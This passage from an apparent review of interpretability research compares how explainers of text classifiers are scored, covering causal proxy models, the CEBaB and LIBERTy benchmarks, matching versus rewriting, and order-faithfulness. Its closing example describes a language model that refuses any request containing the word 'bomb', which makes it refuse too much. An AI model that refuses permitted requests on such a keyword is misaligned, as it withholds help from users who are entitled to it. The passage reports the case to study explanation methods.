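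Wu and colleagues also answer that people can inspect the internal structure of the hidden-state proxy. They measured how much each word of a review contributes to a positive rating through the slice for one concept. Their example review complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the pasta. In a proxy trained without L_label, "loud" counts most strongly against the restaurant through the noise slice, and "friendly" and "waiter" count in its favour through the service slice. "Delicious" also counts through the service slice, which they acknowledge is wrong.

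The full version of the proxy, which uses all three losses and produced the benchmark results, does worse on this illustration. It gives food a score of −0.88, though one would expect a positive score for delicious pasta. The version without L_label gives +1.11. The slices also aren't fully separate. When Wu and colleagues used swaps to remove the influence of food from the proxy's ratings, the correlation between the food labels and the ratings fell by 57.5 percent, but the correlations for other concepts also changed.

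The slices are a property of the proxy. Its training put the information about food into those 192 numbers, but N may store it elsewhere or spread it over the whole network. Inspecting the slices therefore helps someone who deploys the proxy much more than someone who wants to understand N. It is a separate question whether accurate predictions from an opaque model count as an explanation at all.

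### Later surrogates

Few later surrogates have ICaCE-Error scores. *DiConStruct*, by Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), seems suited to the metric because it predicts what a black box's score would be if a concept were present or absent. It imitates the black box with a causal graph in which concepts influence one another and the final score. Moreira and colleagues measured its fidelity by factual agreement, calculated as one minus the mean absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the black box's on the same input. They tested it on bird photographs and online payments.

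In one version of DiConStruct, the strengths of the links in the graph also depend on the black box's score for the input. Moreira and colleagues included this dependence to improve fidelity, but a surrogate that receives the score can match it without learning how the concepts produce it. High fidelity is then even weaker evidence than usual that the surrogate predicts how the black box responds to edited inputs.

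Tests of this kind remain common for concept-based surrogates. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) criticises two earlier surrogate-based measures because they count errors only on the predicted or correct class. It also points out that neither measure depends on the importance an explanation assigns to each concept.

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, report the ICaCE-Error on CEBaB. To test explainers when some concepts have no labels, they hide one or two of the four concepts from every explainer. Their explainer, MCCE, is a linear model of N's output that needs no edited texts for training. Its inputs are the labelled concepts and "pseudo-concepts", which are numbers taken from a neural network's representation of the review after removing everything that the labelled concepts can predict linearly. With two concepts hidden, MCCE scored 1.02 on L2 distance,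 0.56 on cosine distance and 0.66 on NormDiff for BERT. The token proxy, which trained on human edits, scored 1.01, 0.60 and 0.65.

Matching the proxy without edited texts would be a considerable achievement, but there are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, Gao and Chen's L2 scores are on a different scale from those of Wu and colleagues. Approx scored 1.52 for BERT, but its L2 error can't exceed 1.41 if N's outputs are probabilities. Gao and Chen probably used the raw scores from before the conversion to probabilities, which also appear in their derivation. Second, for Llama 3 with one concept hidden, the cosine scores of all three competing explainers are identical to those for RoBERTa, including the standard deviations. This looks like a copying error, so MCCE's apparent lead there (0.51 against 0.57 for the proxy) is unreliable.

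There is also a problem with the stated reason for MCCE's success. Gao and Chen argue that hidden concepts bias the weights of the visible ones and that pseudo-concepts reduce this bias. Let C be the table of visible concept values, Z the pseudo-concepts and y N's outputs. The least-squares weights β and γ must satisfy

Cᵀ(y − Cβ − Zγ) = 0.

Z is constructed so that CᵀZ = 0, so adding the pseudo-concepts doesn't change β. In the food-and-service example, a linear model fitted without the food labels gives service a weight of 0.8 both before and after adding pseudo-concepts.

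MCCE's advantage over the S-Learner must then have another source, most likely that pseudo-concepts carry features of the individual review into the estimate for the edited text. Gao and Chen's version of the S-Learner misses these features entirely, because it subtracts N's output on the original review instead of its own output on that review, and so loses the partial cancellation described earlier.

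Other recent work uses parts of this approach for different purposes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies interchange intervention training to a network that predicts blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, so the trained network is the predictor, not a surrogate for another model. *TimeSAE* (2026) explains black boxes for time series by generating a new series from altered concepts, which is closer to rewriting a review than to imitating N.

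Causal proxy models also have no scores on LIBERTy, the newer benchmark with synthetic texts. Toker and colleagues tested eight explainers on it, and a matching method did best, with an average error of 0.34 over the three distances. They left edited pairs out of the training data because such pairs are rarely available in practice. This rules out the proxies' most successful training method. Proxies could still be trained on sampled pairs, but each LIBERTy dataset has only about 500 texts for training an explainer and at least eight concepts, which means far fewer texts would match on all concepts but one.

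## How the choice of reference edit changes the result

Every error reported so far is measured against the black box's output on one particular edited text. A different edit of the same text would have given a different true effect, so an explainer's error can change even when the explainer and the black box stay the same. This change can be large enough to reverse a ranking. On CEBaB, explainers that rewrite the text with a language model beat explainers that search for a similar text, but on LIBERTy the search explainers do better.

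Reference edits come from four sources.

| Reference edit | Source of the text | What can change besides the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Human edit | a person edits the original | anything the editor alters by accident |
| Sampled text | a search finds an existing text with the right concept values | the writer, the occasion and nearly all the wording |
| Model rewrite | a language model edits the original | anything the model alters by accident |
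| Structural counterfactual | a known causal model regenerates the text, with all noise held fixed | anything that depends on the concept in the causal model |

Sampled texts are the easiest references to obtain but the least suitable. If the reference for the lobster review edited to say the food was bad is another diner's complaint about a bad meal, the measured effect includes the effects of every other difference between the two reviews. An explainer that predicted N's response to bad food exactly would then still have a large error.

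### How much two human editors differ

Abraham and colleagues checked the noise in human editing by comparing 176 pairs of edits, each pair made from the same review with the same goal. In 132 pairs, both texts had a majority star rating, and most of these ratings differed by at most one star. The average ratings, available for all 176 pairs, mostly differed only slightly. They conclude that editing is somewhat noisy but the noise has no major impact on the final rating. The noise matters less when there are only two or three classes.

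A difference of one star may be more serious for the ICaCE-Error. Suppose N returns (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) for one editor's text and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the other's. The L2 distance between these outputs is 1.0, more than the estimated mean length of BERT's effects, 0.82. N's outputs might differ by less than this, but the star ratings can't show whether they do because the ratings come from people.

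An evaluator could get a more useful number by running N on both edits and computing the ICaCE-Error with one edit as the reference and the other as an explainer's substitute text. A rewriter as good as a second human editor would get this error. An explainer could get a lower one by predicting N's average output over all plausible edits, which would make the root mean squared L2 distance about 0.71 times as large. Without the two-edit comparison, it is unclear how much of an error of 0.45 comes from the explainer and how much from the choice of editor.

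Some edits also change more than the concept they are labeled with. One pair in CEBaB consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" CEBaB labels this edit as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, because three of the five workers couldn't tell what the second text implied about ambiance. The majority rating rises from one star to five. An explainer that correctly predicted the effect of removing a complaint about ambiance would do badly on this pair.

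The edits can also be large. Abraham and colleagues measured the edit distance between each original review and its edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. The distances cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, which means many editors replaced most of the review.

### Rewriting and matching on CEBaB

Gat and colleagues used human edits as the reference to compare rewriting with matching, which searches a set of real reviews for a substitute text. The five black boxes they explained were BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of the Llama 2 chat model.

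They also trained their own matcher. Approx treats all reviews with the right concept values as equally good, although some are much closer to the original in style or length. The trained matcher uses an encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector. Among the reviews with the new value of the edited concept, the matcher picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the original's.

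The encoder learns from four kinds of text. If the edit makes the service in the lobster review positive, these are, from best to worst:

1. A rewrite with the right change, such as "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter."
2. A real review with the right values for all four concepts.
3. A rewrite with the wrong change, such as "Excellent lobster and rude waiter.", which drops the decor and leaves the service bad.
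4. A real review with the wrong values, such as "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food."

The four kinds form six pairs, and each pair contributes one term to the loss:

−log( B / (B + W) )

B is the sum of exp(s / 0.1) over texts of the better kind, where s is a text's cosine similarity to the original. W is the same sum for the worse kind. The term is close to zero when the better texts are much more similar to the original than the worse ones. ChatGPT generates the rewrites for training, but the finished matcher works without a language model.

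These are the errors with a single substitute text, averaged over the three distances and the five black boxes:

| Explainer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Rewriting, small model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
| Rewriting, ChatGPT with three human edits in the prompt | 0.30 |
| Rewriting, ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 |
| Trained matcher | 0.52 |
| Approx | 0.58 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 |

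The trained matcher beats the other matching methods but does much worse than every form of rewriting. The main problem seems to be that its stock of about 730 reviews often lacks a good substitute. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the stock, the matcher's error fell to 0.09, so it can usually find a good substitute when there is one. With the ordinary stock, leaving one or two kinds of text out of the loss made little difference, giving a mean L2 distance of 0.66 or 0.67, against 0.65 for the full version. The differences became clear only when the stock also contained edited reviews.

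### How LIBERTy regenerates a text

Toker and colleagues change one concept and rerun the whole generating process instead of editing a text. LIBERTy's three datasets are interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence; posts on a medical forum, used to predict a disease; and personal statements from job applications, used to predict a candidate's quality. Each dataset has a causal graph with at least eight concepts, including the one the black box predicts, and an equation for each concept.

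In the job applications, for example, education runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate:

education = round( 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise ), limited to the range 0 to 3.

Race, age group and gender are numeric codes. Take a woman (gender 0) whose codes for race and age are both 1, and suppose the noise is 0.5. The sum is 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she were a man (gender 1), the sum would be 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Work experience in turn depends on age and education:

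experience = round( 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise ), limited to the range 0 to 2.

If this noise is also 0.5, the extra education raises the sum from 1.3 to 1.6, and experience goes from 6–10 years to 11–25. The reference edit therefore describes a man with a master's degree and a longer career.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turns the concept values into a text of 310 to 350 words on average. It also receives a persona, such as a few facts about the applicant's motivation and family, and a template for the text's structure. Both stay the same in the original and the counterfactual, as does the noise in the equations. The model runs at temperature zero, so it always chooses the most probable next word. Toker and colleagues explain that with random word choice, changing a single concept value often produces an entirely new story.

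This removes randomness, but not side effects. In one of their examples, an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium and every other listed concept stays the same. As expected, the new statement no longer mentions overcoming a difficult background. But it also adds that the applicant has taken opportunities to lead teams, which could easily raise the rating a black box gives the applicant. The difference in N's outputs is exact for this generator, because GPT-4o adds the leadership in response to the changed status, but it is a poor measure of how socioeconomic status itself affects N's output.

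### The ranking reverses

Toker and colleagues explained five black boxes. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on LIBERTy's texts, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without training. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for rewriting. Rewriting had an average error of 0.55 and Approx 0.45 across the three distances, five black boxes and three datasets. Matching with a fine-tuned encoder had the lowest error, 0.34. The encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the black box, such as the disease, and matching picks texts with similar internal representations.

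The reversal holds in most of the 15 combinations of dataset and black box. Fine-tuned matching beats rewriting in 14 of them, and Approx beats it in 13. The exception for fine-tuned matching is GPT-4o on job applications, where rewriting scores 0.43 and fine-tuned matching scores 0.50.

Fine-tuned matching does best on LIBERTy when the black box, like the matching encoder, is a DeBERTa model trained for the same task, with an error of only 0.11 on the nurse interviews. This is puzzling given the results on CEBaB. There, the encoder trained to predict star ratings had an average error of 0.66, no better than a random review, probably because it picks texts that N rates like the original. The same should happen on LIBERTy, especially when the encoder and the black box are so similar.

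Small true effects can't explain this result. Toker and colleagues' figures for how much each concept changes N's output imply a mean effect length of roughly 0.4. Predicting no change would give an error of about 0.6, if each undefined cosine distance counts as 1. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task groups the texts more meaningfully, but this doesn't explain why the same approach failed on CEBaB. Until someone reproduces the result, Approx and a similar method, which compares predicted concept values and scored 0.44, are safer evidence for the reversal.

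### Whether rewriting wins by imitating the editors

Toker and colleagues argue that rewriting does well on CEBaB because language models and human editors both change as little of the text as possible. On this view, a test with human edits measures how well a model mimics human editing rather than how well it estimates causal effects. They suggest that matching does better on LIBERTy because the matched texts come from the same process as the reference edits.

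Some of the evidence supports them. GPT-3's rewrites had much lower errors when its prompt contained human edits instead of sampled pairs, so it benefited from seeing the kind of text that served as the reference. Rewriting also had the lowest error when a language model wrote the reference edits. In Gat and colleagues' dataset of tweets, GPT-4 wrote the references and ChatGPT, the explainer, received almost the same instruction. The average error with one text was 0.41 for rewriting, 0.62 for the trained matcher and 0.65 for Approx. This comparison also put matching at a disadvantage, because every candidate tweet was about a different subject from the original.

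However, the imitation doesn't depend on human examples. ChatGPT scored 0.32 on CEBaB without any and 0.30 with three. Having the explainer and the reference editor perform the same task seems to be enough.

It is less clear that this is a flaw. The causal graph that Gat and colleagues assume for CEBaB has no arrows from one concept to another, so worse food doesn't cause worse service. If that is right, the correct intervention changes only the food, and a rewriter that edits as a careful human does is estimating the right effect. N's output on the human edit is also a real output, and an explainer that misjudged N's response would fail to predict it. The objection is stronger for accidental changes. If people and language models both tend to make a review angrier when they criticise the food, the test counts the extra anger as part of the effect of food and gives the rewriter a better score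 for reproducing it.

The two benchmarks also differ in ways unrelated to imitation. LIBERTy's texts are much longer than CEBaB's restaurant reviews, and a different model rewrites them. The matching methods on LIBERTy average three texts, while Toker and colleagues mention no averaging for rewriting. On CEBaB, averaging ten matches lowered Approx's error from 0.58 to 0.49, and averaging three would probably give most of that gain. Without averaging, Approx might score about 0.5 on LIBERTy, which would remove around half of its lead over rewriting.

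### Direct and total effects

Another possible explanation is that the two benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB's editors changed one concept and held the others fixed. In LIBERTy, changing one concept can change others, and the reference edit includes all the resulting changes.

Gat and colleagues illustrate the difference between direct and total effects with a patient who describes a bad cough and a sore throat to an online doctor. In their causal graph, a cough can cause a sore throat. The direct effect of a weaker cough is the change in N's output when the sore throat stays as it was. The total effect also includes the change in output due to any improvement in the throat. Suppose the weaker cough alone lowers N's predicted probability of a disease by 0.2, and the milder sore throat lowers it by another 0.3. The direct effect is then a drop of 0.2 and the total effect a drop of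 0.5. With two classes, an explainer that estimated the direct effect exactly would be at an L2 distance of 0.42 from the total effect.

Gat and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for both kinds of rewrite. It easily kept the throat symptoms fixed when asked to. When the prompt said that the cough could affect the throat, GPT-4 sometimes made the throat symptoms milder and sometimes left them unchanged. Gat and colleagues note that a language model may not accurately represent how often one symptom follows from the other, and they suggest weighting several rewrites by the correct probabilities.

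If this difference explained the reversal, rewriting should do worst where concepts have the most influence on each other. The opposite is true.

| LIBERTy dataset | Concepts that influence other concepts | Rewriting | Approx | Fine-tuned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 6 of 8 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Nurse interviews | 5 of 7 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Medical posts | 2 of 7 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

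The counts leave out the concept that the black box predicts. In the medical posts, sensitivity to light and nasal congestion can affect a headache, but the other five symptoms affect no other symptom. For those five, the direct and total effects are the same, yet rewriting has its highest error on this dataset. By the same estimate as before, predicting no change would have an error of at most about 0.57, so rewriting appears to do worse than predicting no change.

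Approx provides further evidence against this explanation. Like a minimal rewrite, it is meant to capture the direct effect, because it matches on the old values of all the other concepts, allowing one mismatch if there is no exact match. It still beats rewriting on all three datasets.

Toker and colleagues also tried four prompts on the job applications, with the three black boxes they had trained. When they told Gemini to change one concept and leave everything else alone, the error was 0.59. The other three prompts let some other concepts change as a result of the edit, and their errors were 0.54 to 0.57. Toker and colleagues write that the most detailed prompt, which lists the concepts that may change and those that must not, worked best, and they used it in all other experiments. But its error in their results was 0.57, the highest of those three. The prompt they call "Fix All" had an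 error of 0.54. Its name suggests that all other concepts are held fixed, but the printed version says that some of them may need adjusting.

All four errors are well above those of Approx (0.40) and fine-tuned matching (0.28) for the same black boxes. But the rewriter was only allowed to change other concepts, not told how they should change. No sensible rewriter would give an applicant a master's degree because he is now a man, although LIBERTy's equations can. A better test would give the rewriter the complete list of new concept values. If its error then fell to the level of matching, the missing changes to other concepts would explain the high errors after all, at least for the job applications.

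The medical posts need another explanation. The two kinds of text may treat a missing symptom differently. In LIBERTy's example, the patient's slight weakness disappears from the list of symptoms that GPT-4o receives, and the new post doesn't mention it. A rewriter might have the patient say that she feels no weakness, and N could react to the word "weakness". Alternatively, black boxes trained on GPT-4o's style may respond unpredictably to Gemini's. This can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting did worst for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o (0.78 and 0.79), which had no training on LIBERTy's texts.

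Even if it didn't cause the reversal, the difference between direct and total effects matters to anyone who uses the scores. Suppose a hiring model reads only the applicant's education and ignores gender. With a structural counterfactual as the reference, changing the applicant from a woman to a man can still change the model's output, because the new text also describes a better education. An explainer would then be penalized for correctly reporting that the model ignores gender. The total effect is the right measure for someone asking how the model's decisions would differ if the applicant had been a man. An auditor checking whether the model uses gender needs the direct effect, which is measured by changing only the gender in the text.

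### Synthetic texts and invented graphs

LIBERTy's texts and causal graphs are both artificial, which is an obvious objection to it. The graphs draw on medical literature, a study of nurses in Minnesota and US labour statistics, but Toker and colleagues chose the equations. They call their counterfactuals "silver" for this reason, although the texts are exact counterfactuals under the process they specified.

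They reply that an explanation has to be faithful to the black box, not to the world. If N responds to a spurious pattern in synthetic data, a good explanation should reflect that response, and checking whether it does doesn't require a realistic graph. They add that language models write a growing share of real texts. They also had 13 people assess the data. On average, the annotators rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as the same person's text in a parallel world, and found 94 percent of the concept values in the texts. They found only 85 percent in the job applications, so some concept changes there may hardly show in the text.

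The reply is right that N's outputs on the two texts are real, whatever the origin of the texts, and that the difference between them is a fair target for an explainer. But the ranking of explainers may not carry over to human writing, because it depends on the texts as well as on N. Matching works well when texts with the same concept values are otherwise alike. LIBERTy's texts all come from one language model with a shared pool of templates, and in the nurse interviews the nurse states her age, race, gender and department in answer to direct questions. Real posts on a medical forum vary far more, so a match would be a worse substitute for the missing text.

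The most direct way to tell these explanations apart would be to have people edit some of LIBERTy's original texts, then score the same explainers against both the human edits and the regenerated texts. If rewriting beat matching on the human edits but lost on the regenerated texts, the choice of reference edit would explain the reversal. If matching won on both, the cause would be LIBERTy's texts or the particular explainers that Toker and colleagues tested.

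## Scoring the order of effects instead of their size

L2 distance is meaningless for an explainer such as TCAV, whose scores are on an arbitrary scale. The scores may still rank the effects correctly, which is sometimes all a user needs. Gat and colleagues give the example of judging whether a hiring model is fair, which requires knowing whether an irrelevant concept such as gender affects its predictions more than a relevant one such as experience.

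*Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for decisions about people. To weigh the cost of a discount against its benefit, a company needs to know how much each customer would respond, but if it has a fixed number of discounts to give, it only needs to know which customers would respond most.

### Two definitions of order-faithfulness

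Gat and colleagues define order-faithfulness for average effects. Let S₁ and S₂ be an explainer's scores for two concept changes, and CaCE₁ and CaCE₂ the true average effects on a black box that returns a single number. The explainer is order-faithful for this pair if

E[S₁] > E[S₂] exactly when CaCE₁ > CaCE₂,

where E[ ] is the average over datasets drawn from the same source. The scores need not be close to the effects or proportional to them.

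For LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues turn this yes-or-no property into a score for single inputs. For one text, two concept changes have true effect vectors a₁ and a₂ and predicted effect vectors b₁ and b₂. The score is the share of classes in which a₁ − a₂ and b₁ − b₂ have the same sign. Toker and colleagues average it over texts and then over pairs of changes.

Both effects start from the same original output, so a₁ − a₂ equals N's output on the first edited text minus its output on the second. The score therefore measures whether the explainer correctly predicts which edit leaves each class with the higher probability. That edit can have the smaller effect. For example, if praising the food raises the probability of five stars by 0.1 and criticising the service lowers it by 0.3, the praise ranks first for that class, although the criticism changes the probability more. An explainer that gives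 only unsigned importance scores can therefore get the order wrong even if it ranks the sizes of the effects correctly.

For such explainers, Toker and colleagues compute a global version. For each change to a concept, they add up the absolute values of the average effects on all classes. They then average these totals over the concept's changes and check whether the explainer ranks the concepts in the order of these averages.

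### Right order with the wrong size, and the reverse

Suppose N sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive, and two explainers predict the effects of spoiling the food and spoiling the service.

| | Food | Service | Mean L2 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | (0.32, 0.06, −0.38) | (0.28, 0.04, −0.32) | | |
| Explainer A | (3.2, 0.6, −3.8) | (2.8, 0.4, −3.2) | 4.17 | 1 |
| Explainer B | (0.28, 0.04, −0.32) | (0.32, 0.06, −0.38) | 0.07 | 0 |

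A's scores are ten times too large, but the differences between them have the right sign in every class. B swaps the two effects, so every sign is wrong, although B's predictions are otherwise very accurate, with a mean cosine distance below 0.001.

Cosine distance also wouldn't penalize A for the scale of its scores. Order-faithfulness is more tolerant than cosine distance in that it stays the same if the explainer passes all its scores through any increasing function, such as the tanh that Abraham and colleagues applied to TCAV. However, it is stricter in requiring scores for different changes to share a scale.

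B's score of zero is harsh, since the true effects differ by at most 0.06 in any class and every sign counts fully however small the difference. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues sort people into high and low responders, they avoid a similar problem by weighting each mistake by the distance between the person's true effect and the threshold. If an order score weighted wrong signs by the true difference, B's three mistakes would have an average weight of only 0.04.

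Another option is to compare the whole list of effects at once. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this for language models that explain their own answers. It measures how well the true effects of the concepts in a question align with the probability that the model's explanation cites each one.

### What the theorem assumes

Gat and colleagues prove that explainers based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. Their theorem also includes the result mentioned earlier, that any explainer based only on natural texts, N's outputs on them and the concept labels fails after some small change to the process that generates the data.

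The first half assumes that the texts are independent draws from one source, and that N's output on the approximate counterfactual equals its output on the true one plus an error that is zero on average. The explainer's score is the mean difference between N's outputs on two versions of each text, one with the new value of the concept and one with the old. Because the errors average to zero, the expected scores equal the true average effects and are therefore in the same order.

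The argument depends entirely on the assumption that the error has zero mean. This makes the explainer an unbiased estimator of the effect, and the order follows immediately. The assumption is stronger than necessary, because the order also survives if the explainer overestimates every effect by the same amount. *The Amenability Framework* (2025), which is about ranking people by how much an intervention affects them, shows that bias can even help. If the bias grows with the effect, it pushes the scores further apart, so random noise is less likely to reverse them. Bias does harm when it favours the smaller effect by more than the gap between the two.

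The guarantee also covers only expected scores. Suppose two edits have effects 0.05 apart in every review, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The explainer orders the two edits correctly in only 57 percent of reviews. If its predictions for each edit are averaged over 400 reviews, the order is almost always right.

The second half needs a proof only for explainers that order every pair correctly to begin with. Take a concept that no other concept influences, say food, and suppose its effect exceeds that of service by d. Gat and colleagues add a hidden variable H that determines the food. In natural data, H = 1 exactly when the food has its new value. The new black box is

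N'(x) = N(x) − 2d × [food has its new value] + 2d × [H = 1],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. (The published formula uses the old value, which would raise the effect of food instead of lowering it. This version corrects the slip.)

In natural data the two added terms always cancel, so N' and N give the same outputs and the explainer returns the same scores for both. Setting the food by hand changes the first bracket but not H. The effect of food therefore falls by 2d, to d below the effect of service. If the effects of food and service were 0.6 and 0.2, the effect of food is now −0.2, but the explainer still ranks food first.

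This proves that every such explainer can fail, but not that failure is common. The two halves can also cover the same explainer. Matching with a ready-made text encoder falls under the second half because it uses only natural texts, N's outputs and the labels of the edited concept. Gat and colleagues treat matching as a way to approximate counterfactuals, which also puts it under the first. The two halves remain consistent because the matches no longer have zero-mean errors in the modified world. Whether an explainer approximates counterfactuals therefore depends on how good its substitute texts are, which nobody can tell from the algorithm alone.

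### The scores on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues report these order scores, where higher is better. The score for LEACE, the linear erasure method, covers only the medical posts and three black boxes, so the second column averages the other explainers' scores over the same cases.

| Explainer | Order, all cases | Order, LEACE's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Approx | 0.69 | 0.70 |
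| Rewriting | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| LEACE | | 0.46 |

Toker and colleagues give no score for random guessing, but when there are no ties it averages 0.5 for any number of classes. An explainer that has no information about the two edits is equally likely to give its two predictions in either order. Swapping them reverses every sign and turns a score of s into 1 − s, so the average is 0.5. A random text also scores 0.5, because N(x) cancels here and gives it no advantage.

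Fine-tuned matching is therefore about halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and Approx is a little over a third of the way. Rewriting and LEACE do no better than guessing.

The definition has no rule for ties, which can lower or raise the score. Suppose zero counts as a sign of its own. If the true differences are never exactly zero, an explainer that always predicts no change scores 0, and one that predicts no change in a random fifth of the classes and guesses in the rest scores 0.40. If the true and predicted differences are each zero in 80 percent of classes, independently of each other, guessing scores 0.66. Leaving out classes with no true difference and giving half a point for each predicted tie restores a chance level of 0.5.

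Ties may explain the strangest result, rewriting's score of 0.10 for Llama 3.1 on the medical posts. Without ties, reversing all its predictions would score 0.90, far above fine-tuned matching's 0.66. Exact ties in its predictions, or a fault in processing them, seem more likely than a rewriter being so reliably wrong. The true effects are probably not the problem, because the five matching methods scored 0.60 to 0.66 against the same ones.

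Llama 3.1 accounts for much of rewriting's low average. Without it, rewriting scores 0.54 and Approx 0.72, so rewriting rises slightly above chance but remains far behind.

### Why the theorem does not rescue rewriting

The first half of the theorem is meant to favour explainers like rewriting, yet on LIBERTy every matching method orders effects better than rewriting does. This may be partly because LIBERTy scores single texts, where even unbiased errors often reverse the order. The global scores are a fairer comparison because they use average effects, although they rank concepts by the size of their effects and ignore the sign.

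| Global order score | Nurse interviews | Medical posts | Job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Approx | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

On the nurse interviews, rewriting matches Approx after averaging, as expected if most of the rewriting errors cancel. On the medical posts, rewriting stays at chance even after averaging, which suggests that the errors there do not average to zero and that the theorem's main assumption fails. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the rewriter's edits, which they say follow heuristic assumptions instead of the process that generated the texts. Averaging over more texts won't remove the bias of a rewriter that makes the same kind of mistake in every text.

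These global scores are imprecise because seven concepts form only 21 pairs. For each black box, a random ranking's score would have a standard deviation of 0.16. The combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV is a natural candidate for an order score because its scale is arbitrary, but it did no better than a random ranking, scoring 0.44, 0.33 and 0.45 on the three datasets.

### Averaging three distances into one error

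Alongside the order score, Toker and colleagues report one error for each explainer, the unweighted mean of L2 distance, cosine distance and NormDiff. Using a single error keeps the results readable across 15 combinations of dataset and black box, and stops anyone from picking the distance that favours their own method. On the overall averages, this error ranks the explainers in almost the same order as order-faithfulness does.

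The mean is hard to interpret, though, because the three parts overlap. L2 distance includes the size error and the direction error, so each counts twice, with weights that nobody chose. In the earlier worked example, prediction A halved the true change and prediction B moved the probability to the wrong class, but their combined errors are nearly the same, at 0.26 and 0.27.

Gat and colleagues print the three distances as well as their mean, and their CEBaB results contain a real example. Averaged over five black boxes, with one match each, two of their baselines scored as follows:

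| | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review with the new value | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Encoder trained on star ratings | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

For all five black boxes, the encoder is better on L2 distance and the random review is better on cosine distance, so the two look equivalent on the mean.

The different ranges also cause a problem when true effects are small. Cosine distance can still reach 2, while L2 distance and NormDiff tend to shrink with the effect. On the nurse interviews, Llama 3.1's outputs barely changed in response to any concept. The sensitivities that Toker and colleagues report imply a mean effect length of about 0.15. If each undefined cosine distance counts as 1, predicting no change would give a combined error of about (0.15 + 1 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.43, close to the 0.42 that Approx scored.

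For Qwen 2.5 on the same interviews, Approx had a higher error, 0.48, so its explanations of Llama look slightly better. But the order scores, 0.51 for Llama and 0.76 for Qwen, show that Approx had learned much about how Qwen responds to edits and almost nothing about how Llama does. The combined error obscures this because Llama's effects were small. Reporting the three distances with their mean, and the score for predicting no change, would have made the difference visible.

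## What a low error shows about the black box

A low ICaCE-Error means that an explainer predicted roughly how N's output changed for the edits in a test. Researchers usually want to conclude that the explainer is also faithful to N. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. A faithful explanation is accurate about how the model reaches its output.
2. The way a model reaches its output shows in how the output responds to edits.
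3. The edits in the test are the ones that matter.
4. A person can learn something usable from the explainer.

### Faithfulness as accuracy about the process

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation.

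Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They therefore reject users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. They also reject people's opinions of an explanation, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model. The ICaCE-Error avoids both problems by comparing the surrogate's predictions with N's own outputs.

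The ICaCE-Error measures faithfulness by degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. An explanation simplifies the model, so there is nearly always some input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg want a standard for when a method is faithful enough to be useful, but nobody has established such a threshold for the ICaCE-Error.

A low error means only that the test found few cases where the surrogate wrongly predicted N's response to an edit. A high error is easier to interpret. If the surrogate predicts a drop of 0.8 for a service edit that leaves N's output unchanged, the surrogate is wrong about N, provided the reference edit is sound.

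### Two mechanisms with the same responses

The second premise depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They say existing tests rely on this assumption, but they leave open whether it is true.

Black boxes that work differently can give an explainer the same error. For example, two black boxes might both return 0.9 if a review is positive about food and service, and 0.1 otherwise. Black box A checks the food first and checks the service only if the food is good. Black box B gives one point for good food and one for good service, and returns 0.9 if the total is two. Their outputs agree for all four combinations of good or bad food and service, so every edit has the same effect on both. Any explainer that uses only texts and outputs therefore gets the same error for both.

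The difference between A and B appears when someone changes their internals. Suppose an engineer removes the part of each model that handles service. A then returns 0.9 whenever the food is good, while B never reaches two points and so always returns 0.1. The engineer could not have predicted this from an explainer, even one with zero error. Detecting the difference requires changing internal values, as Geiger and colleagues do when they copy values from one run to another.

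The usual reply is that people need to predict a model's behaviour, not understand its mechanism. A loan applicant who asks whether a higher income would have changed the decision doesn't need to know the order in which the bank's model checked the fields. For language models, *Self-CTRL* (2026) likewise counts an explanation as useful if it helps an outside observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Its example is a model that refuses a request exactly when the word "bomb" appears. This is a bad policy, but an accurate description of it lets an auditor predict when the model will refuse too much or too little.

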